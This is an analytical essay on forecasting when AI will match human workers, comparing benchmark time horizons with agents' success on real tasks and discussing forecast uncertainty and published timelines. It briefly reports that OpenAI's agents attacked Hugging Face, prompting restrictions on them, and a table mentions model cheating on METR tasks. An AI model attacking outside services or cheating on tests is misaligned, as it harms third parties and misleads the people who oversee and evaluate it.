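SWE-bench gives a model a real problem from an open-source software project and uses automated tests to score its solution. In 2026, METR asked people who maintain such projects to review AI-written code that had passed. They would have rejected about half of it, because it violated the project's conventions, broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. At that rate, a model with a SWE-bench score of 60% would produce acceptable code for about 30% of the problems, and a model with a perfect score would do so for about 50%.

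Maintainers often send back human code too, so the human acceptance rate is below 100%. To predict when AI will match human programmers on acceptance, a forecaster needs to know how much human code the same reviewers would accept. An AI might also fix its code after a comment or two, as human contributors do.

For its November 2026 update, METR also tested work that depends on judgement. Kinniment and colleagues had models design new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this task, while those of a year ago were "clearly below the bar", so an evaluation must be able to meet METR's bar without being useful to its researchers. The ratings show progress, but two verbal grades a year apart can't be converted into a doubling time. In another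 task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such judgement-based tasks will remain hard to establish.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in October 2025. It gives AI agents projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, in fields such as design, video and architecture, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. At launch, the best agents succeeded on only a few per cent of the projects, although Claude Opus 4.1 had reached a win-or-tie rate of 47.6% on GDPval. Both tests use professional work and human judges, so two realistic tests can still give very different results. The launch result is too old to show how well current agents would do.

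AI can do better on real projects when progress is easy to measure. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's comparison of AI agents with these volunteers. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then tested six models on improving a March 2026 version of the speedrun, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%.

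METR calls the budget at which AI and human spending bring the same improvement the *expenditure horizon*. Below that budget, spending on AI brings more improvement. The highest estimate was $3,300, which would buy 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. METR stresses that the human costs are very uncertain. An expenditure horizon also measures value for money, not the chance of finishing a task as a time horizon does. Still, the newer models made a useful contribution to a real project where the older ones had made none. It helped that they could check whether an idea worked by timing the result.

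### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI has published much more detailed data on the tasks that its researchers give to coding agents. For OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), which appeared in September, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded. The company grouped the tasks by how long a person would take, according to an estimate. An update in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives these success rates for agents working on their own:

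| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates differ widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

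A change in the mix of tasks can therefore look like a change in ability. If a fifth of all tasks shifted from writing code for running models to monitoring training, the overall success rate would rise by 0.2 × (79 − 25), or about 11 points, even if the agents did not improve. That is nearly half of the 23-point gain on two-to-four-hour tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the gain may come from researchers' choices about what to delegate. There is some evidence for this in the September report, which found notable increases between January and August in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work on which agents do best.

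The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 30% of outcomes were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, their success rate on all tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The missing tasks are probably the hardest to check, so this record of real work, like a benchmark, may favor tasks that are easy to check.

A task can also count as a success when a human helped. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. A forecaster therefore can't simply combine the September figures with November's rates for agents working alone.

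An agent that fails half the time can still be valuable if it is fast and someone can easily recognise its failures. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than the help of a mid-career engineer together with a model from 2024. But a forecast of when AI will match people at the work itself should be based on success rates rather than on such preferences.

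### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that benchmark trends are badly misleading. Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. From the two companies' data, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

Naam compares these times with benchmark horizons inferred from the ECI. Among models that METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five ECI points. The inferred horizons are roughly nine hours at OpenAI and six at Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' horizons on real work. He also puts the gap between real work and the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, at more than 100-fold.

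Naam has already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for cases where researchers give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, or where the agents' tools break. He says this changes none of his overall conclusions much. The adjustment is reasonable, because a benchmark's designers try to remove faulty tasks.

The 80% horizon is also hard to estimate when some tasks are impossible. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible for anyone. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent then has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones (0.80 / 0.85). To succeed at 50% of all requests, it needs only 59% of the possible ones. If the logit of the success rate falls by 0.46 each time tasks double in length, as it does between OpenAI's two groups in October, the impossible requests divide the 80% horizon by eight but the 50% horizon by only 1.7. A small error in the estimated share of impossible tasks can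 therefore change Naam's 16 minutes a lot.

The 50% horizon is a better basis for comparison, and the published success rates are enough to estimate it. If the geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, represent the two groups, a logistic curve through October's rates crosses 50% at 2.2 hours and 80% at 16 minutes. The 80% figure matches Naam's estimate, but partly by luck, because his includes the adjustment.

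The next table compares these horizons with several benchmark results. The last column shows how much of each gap would remain if newcomers took ten times as long as experts, which Naam gives as the upper end of the estimates.

| Success rate and source of the benchmark horizon | Benchmark | OpenAI's tasks | Gap | Gap if newcomers take ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, inferred from the ECI by Naam | 8.8 hours | 16 minutes | 33 | 3.3 |
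| 80%, Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks | 4 hours | 16 minutes | 15 | 1.5 |
| 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's tasks in June, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 2.2 hours | 5 | 0.5 |
| 50%, the same result extended to October at 3.6 months per doubling | 24 hours | 2.2 hours | 11 | 1.1 |

The rows for Claude Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.6 Sol in June probably understate the gap, since they compare older models with agents used in October. The other two rows depend on extrapolation. Even so, they show how much of the 33-fold gap depends on the choice of an 80% success rate and on which people the agents are compared with. The full tenfold correction could explain nearly all of the gap at a 50% success rate.

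The full correction may not be right. OpenAI's September report describes the human times only as estimates of how long "a human" would take. If the estimates are for an engineer without any background, the difference between newcomers and experts no longer explains the gap. Having both groups do some of OpenAI's tasks would settle this, but outsiders don't have access to the tasks.

The correction also doesn't help forecast when AI will match experienced employees. If an expert needs 16 minutes for a task that takes a newcomer nearly three hours, the AI's benchmark horizon is longer because the AI is being compared with a slower person. A forecaster who uses an experienced employee as the human level has to keep this part of the gap.

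A gap of this size also doesn't show that AI is poor at all work outside benchmarks. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, so differences between kinds of task can be as large as Naam's gap between a benchmark and a workplace. His comparison is good evidence that a benchmark horizon of nine hours shouldn't be read as nine hours of an OpenAI researcher's work, but applying the same 33-fold correction to lawyers or illustrators would be a guess.

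### Why a widening gap matters more than a wide one

Let H be the horizon on a benchmark, W the horizon on real work, and G the gap between them, so that W = H / G. On a logarithmic scale,

log₂ W = log₂ H − log₂ G.

If G stays at 33, the line for real work runs parallel to the benchmark line, about five doublings lower. AI then reaches any threshold, such as a day or a year of human work, about five doubling times later on real work than on the benchmark. The forecaster can keep the benchmark's slope and only has to correct its level.

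If G is growing, the two lines have different slopes. Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and the real one every eight. The gap then doubles every eight months. A real-work threshold two doublings away takes 16 months to reach instead of the eight that the benchmark slope implies, and a threshold ten doublings away takes 80 months instead of 40. No fixed correction to the level works for both thresholds, because the error in the forecast grows with the number of doublings.

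Naam argues that the gap is widening. He writes that OpenAI's real horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's results projected. This is the most important part of his argument, because if the gap weren't widening, steady exponential growth would make up for even a 100-fold gap in about seven doublings.

A plausible reason for such a difference is that the speed-up Epoch AI found was mainly in programming and mathematics. If training continues to favour tasks that a program can check, the gap could widen for years.

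OpenAI's published success rates give a less clear answer. A forecaster can fit separate curves for March and October, which lets the effect of task length change between the two months, or give both curves the same slope. The results are:

| Slope of the curve | Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each month | 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
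| Separate for each month | 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| Shared | 50% | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 3.5 months |
| Shared | 80% | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 3.5 months |

METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. With separate slopes, the gap between METR's trend and OpenAI's tasks roughly triples in seven months at an 80% success rate, but grows by less than half at 50%. With a shared slope, the gap doesn't grow. The same four success rates can therefore support or contradict Naam's conclusion.

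Both groups of tasks are much longer than 16 minutes, so the 80% horizon is an extrapolation. If October's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 38% instead of 35%, the curve with its own slope would put the 80% horizon at six or seven minutes. At 32%, it would be 28 minutes. Better results on long tasks would shorten the estimated 80% horizon because they flatten the curve. The 50% horizon would stay between about 2.0 and 2.4 hours in either case. The headline success rates therefore don't show that the 80% horizon has hardly grown, though OpenAI's charts also cover shorter tasks, which should make it easier to estimate.

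Nguyen and Fithian's benchmark work supports a shared slope, but real tasks could differ. If a fixed share of requests are ambiguous or impossible, a better model will succeed more often on long tasks, while its success rate on short ones stays just below a ceiling. The 80% horizon would then grow slowly even if the model were improving quickly on every task that can be done.

### Harder tasks and other changes at work

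The tasks may also have changed. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks as agents improved. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because two half-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

Suppose that in June, agents succeed at 80% of routine half-hour tasks and 30% of open-ended ones, and that 80% of their tasks are routine. Their overall success rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. By October, their success rates have risen to 85% and 40%, but researchers now trust them with more open-ended work, so only half of their tasks are routine. Their overall success rate has fallen to 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 40% = 62.5%, even though they have improved at both kinds of task.

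The effect can also go the other way. Researchers who learn what agents are good at may stop giving them other tasks, which raises the success rate even if the model hasn't improved. OpenAI's data contain signs of both effects, so they don't show which is larger. The only way to find out is to give old and new models the same tasks.

The working environment changed as well. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs its training containers, then restored it with significant restrictions. In August it moved work with its Astra model into more secure environments. These measures could have made some tasks harder for agents between June and October for reasons unrelated to their ability. Even without such disruption, four months is a short period for estimating a slope.

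Google's nine-minute figure supports Naam on the size of the gap, but it can't show whether the gap is growing because the company has published results for only one period. Anthropic has published no comparable data on real tasks, and according to Infobae, METR itself cautions that the index behind its estimate for Anthropic may exaggerate the real improvement.

The evidence for a large gap at an 80% success rate is much better than the evidence that the gap is widening. Kwa and colleagues' results on messy tasks suggest the gap is roughly constant, but the difference between work that is easy to verify and work that is hard to verify is a good reason to expect it to grow. OpenAI's own results fit either view. A forecaster should correct the level for the gap now and treat the slope as uncertain, rather than assuming the benchmark slope is right or replacing it with the slow growth Naam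 finds over four months.

### Correcting a forecast

A forecaster who has access to some real work can measure the gap directly:

1. **Draw a random sample of tasks that people have recently done.** It should include tasks that nobody would have thought of giving to an AI. Tasks that users chose to delegate are a biased sample, and the bias changes as models improve.
2. **Record the human time and the human result.** The time should come from the people who normally do the work, if they are the human level in the forecast. Their work also needs review, because clients sometimes reject it too.
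3. **Run two models released at least a year apart on the same tasks.** Each model gets the files, tools and instructions that an employee would have had. If the older model is no longer available, the forecaster needs saved results from when it was.
4. **Have the usual client or manager judge all the work together.** The judges shouldn't know which model or person produced it, and they should apply one standard to everything. An uncertain result should stay in the data as uncertain.
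5. **Compare both models' real horizons with their benchmark horizons.** The newer model's gap corrects the level of the trend line. The change in the gap between the models corrects its slope.

Suppose the older model has a benchmark horizon of four hours and a real horizon of 30 minutes, and a model released a year later has a benchmark horizon of 32 hours and a real horizon of two hours. The benchmark horizon has doubled three times, or once every four months, while the real horizon has doubled twice, or once every six months. The ratio of the benchmark horizon to the real one has grown from 8 to 16.

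If the threshold is a 32-hour horizon on real work, the benchmark trend suggests that AI has just reached it. If we correct only the level of the trend, the current horizon is two hours, and the four doublings needed to reach 32 hours take 16 months at the benchmark's pace. If we also correct the slope, they take 24 months.

A small sample can measure the real horizon much more precisely than its change over time. With 100 independent tasks, a success rate near 50% and the slope from OpenAI's October data, the 95% interval for the real horizon is about ±0.9 doublings, which is precise enough to detect a gap of five doublings. But with a fresh sample of 100 tasks for each model, the interval for the change between them is about ±1.2 doublings. If the gap doubles every eight months, the models would have to be about 14 months apart for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

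Using the same tasks for both models makes the comparison more precise, because a task that is unusually hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A larger sample also helps, but quadrupling the number of tasks only halves the width of the interval. If someone tests two models released six months apart on 100 tasks and finds no significant change in the gap, that is weak evidence that the gap is constant. The forecast should then include dates for both a constant and a widening gap, with more weight on whichever fits the sample better.

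## Turning a fitted line into a range of dates

A forecaster who has corrected a trend line for real work still has to say how far off the date could be. If the trend is exponential, the date comes from a short formula:

date = now + doubling time × log₂(target / current)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. Suppose, for illustration, that the best model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and that the threshold is a working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon then has to grow 50-fold, which is 5.6 doublings. That takes 20 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, and 40 months at the older figure of seven. If horizons on real work stay 33 times shorter than on benchmarks, as estimated for OpenAI's tasks at an 80% success rate, AI needs another five doublings, which add 18 months at the faster rate and 35 at the slower one. The forecast therefore ranges from 20 to 75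 months, depending on the doubling time and whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is included.

Six things can make the date wrong:

- noise in the individual results;
- the slope of the line;
- today's level;
- the place of the threshold;
- the form of the curve;
- the gap between the benchmark and real work.

### What a regression interval covers

Statistical software that fits a line also gives an interval around it. If n results scatter around the line by a typical amount s, the standard error of the line at time t is

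s × √(1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where the tᵢ are the models' release dates and t̄ is their average. The first term comes from uncertainty about the line's height. The second comes from uncertainty about its slope, and it grows with the distance from the middle of the data.

Suppose twelve models came out two months apart, with horizons that doubled every 3.6 months and scattered around the trend by half a doubling. The standard error of the fitted line is 0.27 doublings at the last release and 0.67 twenty months later, when nearly all of it comes from uncertainty in the slope. If the line is at 40 hours at the last release, the 95% interval for reaching 2,000 hours is 16 to 27 months after that release.

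That interval accounts for noise and for uncertainty in the slope and level, but only if the errors are independent and the true trend is exponential. It leaves out uncertainty about the threshold, the curve, the gap and the start date. METR's interval for the doubling time is 162 to 223 days since 2019 and 107 to 161 days since 2023. The two don't overlap, though newer tasks explain part of the difference. A forecaster who relies on either interval alone treats the other's central estimate as very unlikely.

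### How errors grew for 53 technologies

Backtests show how wrong extended trends tend to be. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar panels, Japanese beer and many chemicals. They went back to each possible year, fitted a trend to the previous five yearly changes in cost, and extended it by up to 20 years. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

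Their model is a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ the average yearly change and n a random shock. In an ordinary regression, a shock in one year has no effect on later years, because the cost is expected to return to the line. In a random walk the shock persists, so the forecast starts from the latest value instead of the line. The estimate of μ depends only on the first and last values, since the values in between cancel out.

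Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of yearly changes used, and τ the number of years ahead. The expected squared error, divided by K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast extends further ahead than the data extend back. The fraction in front accounts for K being an estimate. The actual errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice the predicted size because neighbouring years tend to have similar shocks. Correcting for this correlation made the predicted errors match the actual ones well.

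A series of time horizons from 2019 to 2026 contains seven yearly changes. If they average two doublings a year, with a typical shock of one doubling, the forecast for three years ahead is six doublings. The formula gives a typical error of 2.5 doublings for that forecast, and the correction for correlation raises it to roughly 3.2. An error of that size would make the forecast horizon too high or too low by a factor of nine, and would shift a crossing expected in three years by more than a year and a half.

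One doubling is a reasonable guess for the shock. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, and the two curves they fitted to this relationship give 0.9 and 1.5 doublings for a technology that improves this fast. Both figures are extrapolations, because even DNA sequencing, the fastest of their 53 technologies, improved more slowly.

A trend that starts in 2024 has only two yearly changes, and the formula needs more than three. Quarterly data would give more points, but neighbouring quarters are probably more strongly correlated than neighbouring years, and the slope would still depend on how far horizons rose in under three years. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts kept improving as they used more history, up to 16 years, although their data included some lasting changes of trend. This is a reason to give the long-run slope some weight even when a recent one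 looks different.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors may still be too small to use as a guide to AI. They dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, and a forecaster in the past could not have known which to drop. Even so, their method produces wide ranges. Solar panel prices had fallen by about 10% a year for 33 years, yet they gave a 5% chance that prices would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

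### How far today's level can move

METR (2026) warned in January that many people overstate the precision of its time horizons. In March, METR showed how far reasonable changes to the analysis would move the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time:

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
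| Correction for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks and corrected human times | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, the 50% horizon falls even though more tasks count as solved. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming flatter. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, beyond most of the data, and 80% at a shorter one. This is why the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, when METR removed these failures. The error that METR corrected that month had a similar effect, because its software penalised steep curves. Using other types of curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

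The private-task result depends on very few tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on a handful of public machine-learning problems, and without them its horizon fell by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

The correction for human times is the least certain. METR found that about 80% of its estimates for tasks without measured times are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. METR roughly estimates the correction for the best models at 30%, but can't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

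Going from 12 hours to 5.3 is a drop of 1.2 doublings, which would take four months to make up at the fast rate and eight at the slow one. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions. The interval of 5 to 66 hours, which accounts for that choice, spans 3.7 doublings, or 13 months even at the fast rate. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

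Most of these changes affect the newest models more than the older ones, so an error in the level also produces an error in the slope. Suppose horizons appear to have doubled every 3.6 months for two years and now stand at 40 hours, but the true current figure is 20. A line through the first and last points then doubles every 4.2 months, with 6.6 doublings remaining instead of 5.6, and reaches the threshold in 28 months instead of 20. Correcting only the level would add just 3.6 months to the forecast.

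### Simulating the date

To combine several uncertain inputs, a forecaster can give each one a range and let a computer try many combinations. With a gap G between the benchmark and real work, the formula becomes

date = now + doubling time × log₂(G × target / current)

The simulation has four steps:

1. **Choose a distribution for each input.** A lognormal distribution suits quantities that could be wrong by a factor. It makes twice the middle value as likely to be exceeded as half of it is to be undershot.
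2. **Draw one value of each input at random.** One draw might give a current horizon of 55 hours, a threshold of 1,200 hours, a 14-fold gap and a doubling time of 6.1 months.
3. **Calculate the date.** This draw needs log₂(14 × 1,200 / 55) = 8.3 doublings, which take 50 months.
4. **Repeat 10,000 times and sort the results.** The 1,000th date is the 10th percentile, the 5,000th the median and the 9,000th the 90th percentile.

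The ranges in the next table are judgements. The range for the doubling time runs from METR's fastest published estimate to its original one. The range for the gap is centred on eight because the comparisons with OpenAI's tasks gave smaller gaps at a 50% success rate than at 80%. When every input has its middle value, the crossing comes after 39 months. The last column shows how far it moves when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values.

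| Input | Middle value | 80% range | Months until the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.9 to 7 months | 25 to 61 |
| Gap to real work | 8-fold | 2-fold to 32-fold | 30 to 48 |
| Threshold | 2,000 hours | 500 to 8,000 hours | 30 to 48 |
| Current horizon | 40 hours | 20 to 80 hours | 34 to 43 |

When all four vary independently, the median is 38 months and the 80% range runs from 21 to 66 months. Uncertainty about the doubling time widens the range most. Knowing the doubling time exactly would shrink the range from 45 months to 27, while knowing the gap exactly would shrink it only to 41.

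The doubling time matters so much here because the forecast multiplies it by nearly nine doublings. If only two doublings remained, varying the doubling time across its 80% range would move the date by eight months, while varying the gap across its range would still move it by 18. A forecaster should therefore focus on measuring the gap and defining the threshold when the threshold is close, and on estimating the doubling time when it is distant.

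This simulation draws the current horizon and the doubling time separately, although their errors are often correlated. It also assumes a constant gap. If the gap is growing, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the simulation should use the longer doubling time for real work.

The doubling time can also change, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts. If horizons double every 3.6 months for another year and every seven months after that, the benchmark horizon takes 28 months to go from 40 to 2,000 hours, compared with 20 months if the fast pace continues. To allow for such changes, the forecaster assigns a probability to each form of the curve, and the computer randomly picks a curve using those probabilities before it draws the other inputs.

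The forecast can't be better than the ranges put into it, and knowledgeable people sometimes choose ranges that are too narrow. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR estimated a speed-up of about two times for Anthropic.

### The AI 2027 model and its critic

The best-known simulation of this kind accompanied AI 2027. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* summarises the April 2025 version, which forecasts when the leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One method extends the trend in METR's 80% horizon until it reaches a threshold. The other starts from the date when AI is expected to reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning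 research tasks, and adds time for each remaining gap between that benchmark and real work. Both methods then move the date earlier because they assume that better AI speeds up AI research.

The physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the code and objected mainly to the shape of the curve. The simulation started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. In about 40% of runs growth was exponential, and in about another 40% it was superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In the superexponential runs, n doublings take

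4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

As n grows, this approaches 45 months and never exceeds it, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035.

A superexponential curve also reduces the effect of disagreement about the threshold. One of the two main forecasters thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1.5 months, and the other, Eli Lifland, thought ten years. Those horizons are about 10 and 16 doublings from 15 minutes. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, reaching them takes 45 and 73 months, a difference of more than two years. On the superexponential curve, it takes 29 and 37 months, so an 80-fold disagreement changes the date by only eight months. These figures leave out the speed-up from AI research. Which input matters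 most therefore depends on the curve, so a forecaster should repeat the test of each input for every curve in the simulation.

According to titotal, the original simulation varied the doubling time but kept the 15 minutes and the 10% the same in every run. That makes the range too narrow, because the 10% was a guess and one of the most influential numbers in the model. In the part based on RE-Bench, the write-up showed a curve fitted to the benchmark's scores, but the code used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, which differed considerably from the fitted ones.

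To show how little the data could settle, titotal drew six curves that could each be defended with METR's results up to early 2025:

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradually accelerating growth | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
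| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 10 hours | never | never |

titotal endorses none of them. They still make the point that a simulation with only one or two of these shapes in it will give a range that is too narrow, however many times it runs.

AI Futures Project accepted some of the criticism. Fixing one bug in the calculation of research speed moved the median by nine months. With Lifland's inputs, the median of the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the group made all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of its own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A revised version also put a range on the 10%. The intervals a simulation produces don't account for mistakes in its own code or design. Outsiders could find these mistakes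 because the group had published the code and offered to pay for corrections.

The group did not change its view on the shape of the curve, and replied that superexponential growth deserved more than the 45% weight it had received. It argues that an AI that can do everything people can do has an infinite horizon by definition, because no human task is too long for it. If AI reaches that point with a finite amount of training, doublings have to get shorter along the way. The group also thinks that the skills for very long tasks overlap more than the skills for short ones, so each further doubling should be easier.

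titotal doubts this second claim, because language models have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of short ones. The original write-up had itself conceded that the horizon may never become infinite, since METR counts how often a model succeeds, not whether it beats a person. If success keeps falling as tasks get longer, there is always a length at which it drops below 80%. The argument from infinity is good enough to give accelerating curves real weight, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts or that it should be 10% per doubling.

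titotal also objects to basing life decisions on models like this at all, and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The group agrees about such plans but replies that people can't avoid the question. Someone who decides to go to law school is already betting on a date, and a flawed model with its assumptions written down is better than intuition alone.

A simulation can also make predictions that can be checked before the final date. AI Futures Project mentions predictions of time horizons and of coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers. If time horizons have only quadrupled a year from now, runs in which they double every three months will no longer fit the data, and the forecaster can give those runs less weight.

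### Reporting the result

A single date hides all of this, and so does a range without its conditions. In the simulation above, every run eventually crosses the threshold because growth never stops, which makes its long-run figures far too confident. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance to a lasting plateau, a long pause in development or a shortage of chips or power that ends the trend, and counts all of these as "after 2040 or never". Counting from 1 December 2026, the forecast changes as follows:

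| | Growth never stops | With 20% for "after 2040 or never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | summer 2028 | autumn 2028 |
| Median | early 2030 | mid-2030 |
| 90th percentile | spring 2032 | after 2040 or never |
| Chance by the end of 2028 | 18% | 15% |
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 72% | 58% |
| Chance by the end of 2035 | 99% | 80% |

The median moves by about half a year, but the 90th percentile no longer has a date. Readers planning for the early cases can use either column, but those who need to know whether it will happen by 2035 need the second. Probabilities by given years are also easier to check and compare across forecasters than percentiles, because all forecasters can use the same years.

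The written forecast should state the threshold, the success rate, the gap, the start of the series and any assumptions about outside events. The assumption that development won't pause is substantial now that Anthropic's chief executive has called for slower progress, as Infobae reports. A forecaster can publish the first column on the condition that there is no pause, or publish the second, which includes the chance of one. A forecast that mixes the two can't be scored, because if its date passes during a pause, the forecaster could claim that it never applied.

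## Comparing forecasts with each other and with what happened

Current forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people at their work range from 2027 to 2098. Part of that spread is real disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Much of the rest exists because forecasters predicted different events, answered in different years, or read differently worded questions.

### Current forecasts

The group behind AI 2027 gives the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, arrives before 2028.

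The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from April and May 2026, in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered the same questions. Metaculus collects forecasts continuously and publishes their median.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, summarises the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The researchers answered in December 2024, so their forecasts are almost two years old.

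Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and four other groups to divide their probability among three scenarios for 2030.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | 2027 |
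| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI: AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, on METR's benchmark | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2037 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Superforecasters 2047, experts 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
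| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a text-based Turing test, does well on language and school mathematics tests, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General AI": one system passes a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, scores highly on exam questions and coding problems, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
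| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Economists, published March 2026 (Karger and colleagues) | By 2030, AI makes "moderate" or "rapid" progress | 61% |

Some of these forecasts depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates of 2047 and 2050 apply only if such an AI arrives before 2100, and the median respondent gave that an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the experts' chance of such an AI by 2050 is about 40%, and their median without the condition is later than 2050.

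News coverage tends to report the early end of a range. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) quotes experts in its headline as saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". People who put the chance of that at 10% and people who put it at 60% could both agree with the headline. Zvi thinks an SAR in 2027 is a real possibility but less than 50% likely.

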